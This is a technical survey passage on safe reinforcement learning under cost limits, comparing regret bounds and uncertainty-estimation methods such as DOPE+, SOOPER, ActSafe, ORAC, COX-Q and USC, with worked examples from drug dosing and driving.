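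OptPess-LP (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) was the first algorithm with both zero violations and regret that grows more slowly than $K$. DOPE (Bura and colleagues, 2022) improved the regret bound's dependence on the number of states. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) then improved the dependence on the horizon with DOPE+. The table gives the leading terms as the papers report them, without logarithms.

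| Algorithm | Regret |
|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/\Delta$ |
| DOPE | $H^3\sqrt{S^2AK}/\Delta$ |
| DOPE+ | $H^{2.5}\sqrt{S^2AK}/\Delta$ |
| Lower bound without a constraint | $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$ |

### What a tighter cost estimate changes

All three algorithms plan with a cost estimate of the form $\hat C_h+B_h+U_h$. The term $B_h$ covers errors in immediate costs. The extra term $U_h$ covers errors in transitions, because a policy may look cheaper under the transition probabilities used for planning than it really is. DOPE and DOPE+ choose those probabilities by solving the extended program. DOPE+ also replaces the estimated reward with

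$$\hat R_h+\frac H\Delta(3B_h+U_h),$$

so a large $U_h$ hurts twice, by excluding good policies and by inflating the rewards of poor ones.

Let $E_h(s,a)$ be the total error bound on the transition probabilities from a state and action. DOPE assumes that each misplaced unit of probability could change the future cost by $H$, so its extra term is about $2HE_h$. Yu and colleagues use the fact that the variances of future cost add up to at most $2H^2$ over an episode, compared with $H^3$ if each took its largest value. The leading part of their $U_h$ is therefore $8\sqrt H\,E_h$. For 100 steps, this lowers the coefficient of $E_h$ from 200 to 80, but for fewer than 16 steps, the coefficient is larger than DOPE's.

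The new $U_h$ has additional terms, one of which is at least $10^4H^2S^2(\ln K)^2$ divided by the number of visits. Yu and colleagues tested DOPE+ on a problem with 3 states and 30 steps for 200,000 episodes. Even for a pair visited in every episode, $U_h$ would be above 50,000, while total cost can't exceed 30, so the agent would have had to follow the baseline throughout. But DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE in the experiment, and neither broke the limit, so the researchers presumably used much smaller constants.

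A different problem is that the published reward estimate is capped at $1+\sqrt{\ln(HSAK/\delta)}$ for each action, which can cancel the enlarged bonus. Suppose the agent makes a single decision with a cost limit of 0.1, and the baseline action has zero reward and zero cost. Two other actions each cost 0.2, but one earns 0.5 and the other earns 1. Once the agent has many records of the worse action, that action's estimated reward is about 2.5 per unit of cost. If the better action has hardly any records, its capped reward is about 5 and its upper cost is in the millions. The program then uses the whole cost limit on the worse action, and the agent loses 0.25 in reward every episode. Without the cap, the better action's estimated reward would be about $H/\Delta=10$ per unit of upper cost, and the agent would try it, but the regret proof would have to handle much larger reward estimates.

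DOPE+ also begins by following the baseline alone, because the program has no solution until the baseline passes the cost test. This phase takes on the order of $H^3S^2A/\Delta^2$ episodes. For a dosing task with 50 states, 15 doses and a total margin of 0.192, that is about 14 billion patients, ignoring logarithmic factors. The agent could avoid the wait by using the baseline's known cost, as in the offline case. It would follow the baseline for most patients and an exploratory policy for a randomly chosen few. Even if the exploratory policy might cause an incident every hour, the agent could use it for 0.8 percent of patients without breaking the limit on expected cost, though a clinician would probably reject this plan.

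### Does regret have to depend on the margin?

The lower bound in the table comes from problems without a constraint. It is a fair comparison when $\Delta$ is close to $H$, and Yu and colleagues note that DOPE+ has the best possible dependence on the horizon in that case. In the dosing task, $H/\Delta$ is 125, so DOPE+'s bound is $125\sqrt S$ times the lower bound.

Much of that factor may be unavoidable. Vaswani and colleagues, studying agents with a simulator, proved that allowing no excess cost can multiply the data needed by $H^2/\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ is the margin of the safest policy. An online agent with low regret would also solve their problem, because picking one of its $K$ policies at random gives a safe policy whose expected loss is $R_K/K$. If regret grows like $\sqrt K$, multiplying the data needed by $H^2/\zeta^2$ corresponds to multiplying regret by $H/\zeta$. When the baseline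 is the safest policy, this is the factor $H/\Delta$ in DOPE+'s bound. Their result is for discounted costs, so it doesn't determine the powers of $H$ for fixed-length episodes. But it implies that no algorithm that always stays within the limit can remove the margin from the $\sqrt K$ term in general.

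## Can neural networks supply usable error bounds?

The bounds described so far need either a table with a count in each cell or a fixed list of features. An agent that steers a car from camera images has neither. It usually estimates costs and values with deep neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of parameters that training adjusts to fit the data. A network returns an estimate for any input, even one very unlike the training data, but the estimate doesn't come with an error bound.

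### Why the linear formula doesn't carry over

The linear bound assumes that the features were fixed before anyone saw the data and that the true cost is a weighted sum of them. A network learns its features from the same noisy data it fits, so neither assumption holds.

It is possible to imitate the formula. For small changes in the parameters, a network's output changes in proportion to its gradient $g(s,a)$ with respect to those parameters, so the gradient can stand in for $\phi(s,a)$. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, compute

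$$u(s,a)=g(s,a)^\top\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{B}g_ig_i^\top+\kappa I\Big)^{-1}g(s,a)$$

for a network that estimates future cost. This is the square of $\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$, with gradients for features and a small constant $\kappa$ for $\lambda$. It can rank inputs by how unfamiliar they are, but it isn't an error bound because it has no multiplier. The earlier multiplier contained the term $\sqrt{\lambda d}$. With 100,000 parameters and $\lambda=1$, that term alone is 316, for a cost that can't exceed 1. The sum also runs over a batch of $B$ records instead of the whole dataset, so $u$ doesn't shrink as data accumulate.

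### Disagreement within an ensemble

The usual substitute is an ensemble, in which the agent trains several networks on the same records, each from different random initial parameters, and uses the standard deviation of their predictions to measure uncertainty. The predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where the networks extrapolate.

But the networks' predictions can agree and still be wrong. If the earlier dose with a true risk of 5 percent shows no incidents in its 20 records, every network may learn a risk near zero. Training each network on a different random resample doesn't help, because every resample of those records is also free of incidents. Hoeffding's error bound for the same 20 records is 0.30.

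Even under ideal conditions, a small ensemble gives a poor interval. Suppose each network's error is independent and normally distributed around zero, and the agent takes the ensemble's mean plus or minus $\beta$ standard deviations. With two networks, the interval contains the true value 50 percent of the time for $\beta=1$ and 84 percent for $\beta=4$. Coverage of 95 percent requires $\beta=12.7$. With five networks and $\beta=1$, coverage is 88 percent, but it drops to 54 percent if the networks share half of their error variance. Networks trained on the same data usually share some error, and the amount can't be estimated from their disagreement.

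### Lack of data and randomness

A second problem is separating uncertainty due to lack of data from randomness in the environment. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses several cost critics (networks that estimate future cost) to separate the two. Each critic predicts the quantiles of an episode's total cost, not just its average. The spread of one critic's quantiles represents randomness, while differences between the critics' estimates of the same quantile represent lack of data.

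One test environment is a small maze with two routes to a goal and a cost limit of 5. The long route always costs 4. The short route earns more reward and usually costs 2, but it costs 20 in the 15 percent of episodes when a guard is present. Its average cost is therefore 4.7.

After enough episodes, all the critics' estimates should converge to these figures, while the spread of the short route's cost stays the same. Under a limit on expected cost, the agent should now accept the short route. If it added the cost's standard deviation, 6.4, to its estimate as though that were an error bound, it would reject the route forever.

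McCarthy and colleagues instead limit the average cost of the worst 5 percent of episodes, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The short route has a CVaR of 20, so the agent should reject the route however well it knows the odds. Randomness can therefore shrink the set of allowed policies, but only when the designer limits bad outcomes as well as the average. Lack of data shrinks the set under either limit, but this effect should fade as the agent learns.

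### SOOPER's upper bound on a prior policy's cost

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, uses ensemble disagreement to decide when a learning agent must give up control. The agent has a cautious prior policy $\hat\pi$, which it learned in a simulator or from a fixed dataset. It also has a learned model that predicts the next state as $\mu_n(s,a)$ in episode $n$, with uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$. To bound the prior policy's future cost, it simulates that policy in the model and adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

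$$\bar Q_n(s,a)=\mathbb E_{\hat\pi,\mu_n}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

For a large enough $\lambda$, this is an upper bound on the true cost. Suppose the model's prediction of the next state is off by at most $\beta\|\sigma_n\|$, and the environment adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise blurs the difference between the predicted and the true next state, so the error misplaces at most $\beta\|\sigma_n\|/(2\sigma)$ of the probability. Each misplaced unit can raise the discounted future cost by at most $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost of one step. So it is enough to take

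$$\lambda=\frac{\gamma\,C_{\max}\,\beta}{2\sigma(1-\gamma)}.$$

The value of $\lambda$ in the published theorem is larger by a factor of at least $2(1+\sqrt{d_S})$, where $d_S$ is the number of state variables. With $\gamma=0.99$, nine state variables, $\sigma=0.1$, $\beta=2$ and costs up to 1, the published value is at least 7,920. A model uncertainty of only 0.001 at each step would then add 792 to a total cost that can't exceed 100. Even the smaller $\lambda$ would add 99. In the experiments, the researchers treat $\lambda$ as a tunable setting. On a task where the agent swings up a pole on a cart, larger values made the agent stay within the limit more reliably, while smaller ones gave higher returns.

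At each step, the agent proposes an action from its exploratory policy. It takes the action if the cost so far plus the bound stays below the budget $d$:

$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^ic(s_i,a_i)+\gamma^t\bar Q_n(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

Otherwise the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode. The exploratory policy trains in the learned model, where a simulated episode ends at handover with a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of the prior policy's remaining return. This gives the exploratory policy an incentive to find better behaviour that avoids the handover.

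The safety theorem assumes calibration. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every component $j$ of the true dynamics $f$ must satisfy

$$|f_j(s,a)-\mu_{n,j}(s,a)|\le\beta_n\sigma_{n,j}(s,a)$$

for all states, actions and episodes at once. This is the same kind of requirement as for a safety quantifier, applied to the next state instead of the cost. Kernel models meet it if the assumed norm is right, but nobody has proved it for the neural ensemble that SOOPER uses in practice. The prior policy must also meet the limit under every model that is plausible at the start.

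### The handover rule can overspend

Even with perfect calibration, the published rule can let expected cost exceed its limit. Suppose the agent in the dosing task knows the environment exactly and has a budget of 0.24, with no discounting. The prior policy's first dose is harmless. A stronger dose leaves half the patients stable and half in a poor state, where they average 0.4 incidents under any policy, including the prior one. The stronger dose therefore has an expected cost of 0.2, and the rule accepts it.

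For patients who turn out stable, the agent has incurred no cost so far, so the rule accepts a further action that costs 0.2. For patients in the poor state, the agent hands over, at a cost of 0.4. The average cost is 0.3, a quarter over the budget, because the stable patients' unused budget had already covered the risk to the others when the agent used it again.

The proof does not account for this because it averages over the next states before it considers the handover, although the next state determines whether a handover happens. One repair is to keep a running sum of the expected cost each action adds to the prior policy's, $Q_c^{\hat\pi}(s,a)-V_c^{\hat\pi}(s)$, and to hand over before the sum exceeds $d-V_c^{\hat\pi}(s_0)$. The expected total cost equals the prior policy's expected cost plus the expected value of this sum, so it stays within $d$. In the example, the first dose uses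 0.2 of the allowed 0.24, and the second action would exceed the limit. An agent that only has estimates of these values can apply the same rule if its upper bound at each state and action is at least the immediate cost plus the discounted bound at the true next state.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a real car

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* tested SOOPER on five simulated control tasks whose dynamics differed from those the prior policy was trained on. It compared SOOPER with SAILR, another method that falls back on a safe policy, and with two standard algorithms for cost limits, CRPO and a primal-dual method. Each experiment used five training runs, with costs estimated from batches of 128 episodes. SOOPER's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. Its return matched or exceeded that of every baseline that also stayed within the limit.

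The researchers also trained SOOPER on a small remote-controlled race car, operating at 60 Hz, that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car stayed within the cost limit and ended with roughly twice the prior policy's return. A second version, which started from a prior policy learned from 25,000 recorded transitions (about ten minutes of driving), also improved without exceeding the limit. In simulation, SOOPER remained safe when the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions between −1 and 1, although the theorem doesn't cover this kind of noise.

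The paper cites its experiments as evidence that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are reliable, but safe runs are only indirect evidence. The researchers trained the prior policies to be cautious, and an exploratory policy that starts from a cautious one may keep costs low for a while regardless of the bound. A direct test would stop the agent in many states, run the prior policy from each, and count how often the average cost exceeds the bound.

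### ActSafe's pessimistic set of policies

SOOPER checks one action at a time, so its exploratory policy may be unsafe by itself. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, instead check a whole policy before the agent runs it. A policy $\pi$ passes if its expected total cost stays within the limit under every plausible model:

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal Q_n}J_c(\pi,f)\le d.$$

Here $\mathcal Q_n$ contains every model within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the prediction. If the true dynamics belong to $\mathcal Q_n$, every policy that passes the safety test is safe. Of the policies that pass, ActSafe first runs those with the most uncertain trajectories, because better data from those trajectories allow more policies to pass. Later it looks for the passing policy with the highest return.

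The theorem applies to kernel models with a known norm bound and requires a safe initial policy. It uses a set that grows outward from policies already known to be safe. The set above is described by As and colleagues as a more conservative version that is easier to compute, and its safety follows directly from calibration. On two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the agent used Gaussian processes and incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration. A version that ignored model uncertainty incurred costs but reached a higher return.

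For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replace the infinitely many plausible models in $\mathcal Q_n$ with an ensemble of five neural networks. Even if the true model were like one more random member of the ensemble, a given policy's true cost would be higher than all five predictions with probability 1 in 6. Reducing this probability to 5 percent would take 19 networks. Searching for the best policy raises the risk further, because the search tends to select policies whose cost all the networks underestimate.

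The neural version also starts with a 200,000-step warm-up in which the agent doesn't have to be safe, because a network with random initial weights can't predict danger. After that, over ten training runs on robot navigation tasks, it broke the limit much less than its baselines, with slightly lower returns than one baseline. This safety result is empirical and applies only after the warm-up, so a patient treated during the warm-up would have no protection.

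### Exploring where costs may be lower than they look

An upper bound on cost can also keep the agent from finding a safe solution. In the guarded maze, WCSAC, the standard method for CVaR limits, often took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to overestimates of the long route's cost, which the agent never corrected because it avoided that route.

The ORAC algorithm keeps WCSAC's cautious training but explores with a different policy. At each step, it shifts the action toward higher values of an optimistic reward estimate and lower values of an optimistic cost estimate. The optimistic cost estimate is the mean of the critics' estimates minus a multiple of their disagreement. This estimate gets more weight when it is above the limit and less when it is below. The table shows how many of ten training runs learned the long route.

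| Chance of a guard | Ordinary limit on average cost | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 percent | 0 | 3 | 8 |

The first algorithm took the short route every time, which is correct for a limit on average cost.

In a robot task with a limit of 10 on the average cost of the worst half of episodes, ORAC met the limit at 9.6 with a reward of 13.9, while WCSAC exceeded it at 11.9 with a reward of 14.2. In a simulation where the agent heats and cools a building through power cuts, both met the limit of 720 on the worst 5 percent of episodes, and ORAC's reward was better (−1,299 against −1,418). Outside the maze, most differences are small compared with the variation between runs. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC doesn't guarantee safe exploration. It can't, because it seeks out actions whose costs might be low, and some of those costs will turn out to be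 high.

### Limiting the exploratory step

COX-Q, from Li and colleagues, tries to keep the benefit of optimism while controlling the cost of collecting data. It also shifts each action in a promising direction, but it limits the size of the shift. If the estimated cost is $\hat Q_c$ and rises by $k$ per unit of movement, the shift can be at most

$$\frac{d-\hat Q_c}{k}.$$

With a limit of 10, an estimate of 8 and $k=4$, the largest shift is 0.5. If the estimate is already above the limit, the agent doesn't move toward higher cost, and when reward and cost conflict, it chooses a direction that should improve both.

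This rule uses the critics' mean estimate rather than an upper bound. If the true cost in the example is 11, the agent is already over the limit when it takes its step. Li and colleagues say their analysis assumes accurate cost estimates, so safety here is measured but not proven.

Their hardest test is simulated driving in traffic, with three scenarios and 2,000 test episodes for each. The table shows totals across the three scenarios. Unsafe events are collisions and leaving the road, and the test column also includes serious rule violations. CAL is the method from *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which trains on cautious cost estimates. The last two rows are standard methods that penalize cost.

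| Method | Unsafe events in training | Unsafe events in tests | Timeouts in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 138 | 5 |
| ORAC | 10,641 | 152 | 985 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 253 | 19 |
| SACLag | 5,290 | 330 | 2 |
| CPPOPID | 14,179 | 933 | 0 |

COX-Q had less than half as many unsafe events in training as ORAC, and it almost always finished the drive. But CAL had even fewer in training, and the difference between 138 and 152 in the tests could easily be chance. Each method had only one training run. No method came close to meeting the stated limit of 0.01. An unsafe event has a cost of 10, so, ignoring discounting, the limit allows one event per 1,000 episodes, and COX-Q had 23.

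### Caution where the critic is uncertain

A conservative critic raises its cost estimates so broadly that safe and unsafe actions may look almost equally bad, which leaves the policy with no clear direction for improvement. To address this, Bethell and colleagues' Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) scales the conservative term in training by $\log(1+u)$, where $u$ is the gradient-based score described above, and doubles the weight where the predicted cost is above average.

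The printed formula appears to have the wrong sign. Minimising its conservative term lowers the estimated cost of random actions and raises the estimated cost of recorded ones. This would be cautious if the estimates were of rewards, but they are of costs. The code used in the experiments may differ from the printed formula.

USC also picks the most uncertain records and trains the critic toward costs interpolated from similar, more certain ones. This can smooth out errors, but it adds no information about the environment. If a drug becomes dangerous above some dose, interpolating from lower doses will make the higher ones look safe.

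The table gives reward, then cost, for six simulated robot tasks. Bethell and colleagues list the limit beside each task without defining it, but it is presumably the permitted cost.

| Task | Limit | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
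| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

USC has the highest reward of the three critics on four tasks, so it does reduce excessive caution. But its average cost also exceeds the listed limit on four tasks, and the paper gives no safety proof. The abstract's claim of about 40 percent fewer violations matches the result on CarButton1, where cost fell to 6.01 from 9.50 for an agent with no safety constraint. Both other critics had a slightly lower cost than USC on that task.

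### Do the estimates cover the true error?

The experiments above mostly measure how well policies perform, not whether the error estimates are right, but two of them compare predictions with the truth. In CarGoal2, Bethell and colleagues compared each critic's map of predicted costs with the real hazards. The error in the map's slopes was 0.10 for USC, 0.58 for the ordinary critic and 1.95 for the conservative one. Accurate slopes help a policy move away from danger, but a map with perfect slopes can still underestimate the cost everywhere.

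Li and colleagues compared predicted costs with actual costs in evaluation episodes of five navigation tasks. COX-Q's average error approached zero by the end of training, while the baselines were either too cautious or unstable. Early in training, when the agent had learned least and a safety bound matters most, the predictions were too low, and the agent exceeded the cost limit in both training and tests.

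Cost estimates can have an average error of zero and still lack coverage. If they are 3 too low in half the states and 3 too high in the rest, an agent that looks for low-cost actions will be drawn to the states where costs are underestimated. Li and colleagues name the reliability of the uncertainty estimates as the main limitation of their method. All its critic networks learn from one pooled set of quantiles, which may make them agree on inputs far from the data.

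The SOOPER and ActSafe papers both suggest recalibration as a remedy. Recalibration adjusts the intervals until they contain the right share of held-out outcomes. An agent can easily check this share, but it is an average over the held-out data, and the safety theorems require the intervals to hold for every state and action at once.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction can give a guaranteed error bound for any predictor, including a badly calibrated network. Suppose a network predicts each patient's total cost for the day. For each of 99 patients whose records were not used in training, the method computes how much the actual cost exceeded the prediction (a negative number if it was lower). The 95th smallest of these excesses becomes the allowance. A new patient's cost will be at most the prediction plus the allowance with probability at least 95 percent.

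If the new patient comes from the same population and receives the same treatment policy, the 100 patients are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new patient's excess is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and in at least 95 of those cases it is no larger than the allowance. Because this argument uses only ranks, it holds however wrong the network is, although a worse network gets a larger allowance.

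This guarantee is weaker than a safety quantifier in two ways. The 95 percent is an average over patients, so the bound may fail for every member of a small group. The guarantee also covers the cost a patient actually incurs rather than the expected cost. If one patient in 100 has an incident, the bound "no incident" is correct 99 percent of the time but does not show whether the risk is below 1 percent. A bound on expected cost would have to allow for the worst outcome in the remaining 5 percent of cases, which over 24 hours adds $0.05\times24=1.2$, five times the limit of 0.24.

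A change of policy also breaks exchangeability. Suppose clinicians gave a strong dose to 2 percent of patients, and the network always underestimates the cost of that dose by 1 but predicts the cost of other doses perfectly. Among 99 held-out patients, about two have an excess of 1 and the rest have zero, so the allowance will almost always be zero. The resulting bound is valid for the clinicians' policy but would be wrong for every patient under a new policy that gives everyone the strong dose.

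The importance weights described earlier can correct for this by counting held-out patients who received the strong dose 50 times as much and the others not at all. But over a long episode too few patients remain, only about six of 100,000 in the earlier 24-hour example. With six equally weighted cases, the new patient's excess has a 1 in 7 chance of being the largest of the seven, so no finite allowance reaches 95 percent. Reaching it takes at least 19 cases.

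SOOPER seems better suited to calibration, because it needs a cost bound only for the prior policy, which never changes. Its agent could calibrate the bound on episodes in which the prior policy acts from the start. But the exploratory policy may hand over in states that the prior policy never reaches in those episodes. To calibrate the bound there, the agent would have to let the exploratory policy reach those states and hand over many times before it had a valid bound for deciding when to hand over.
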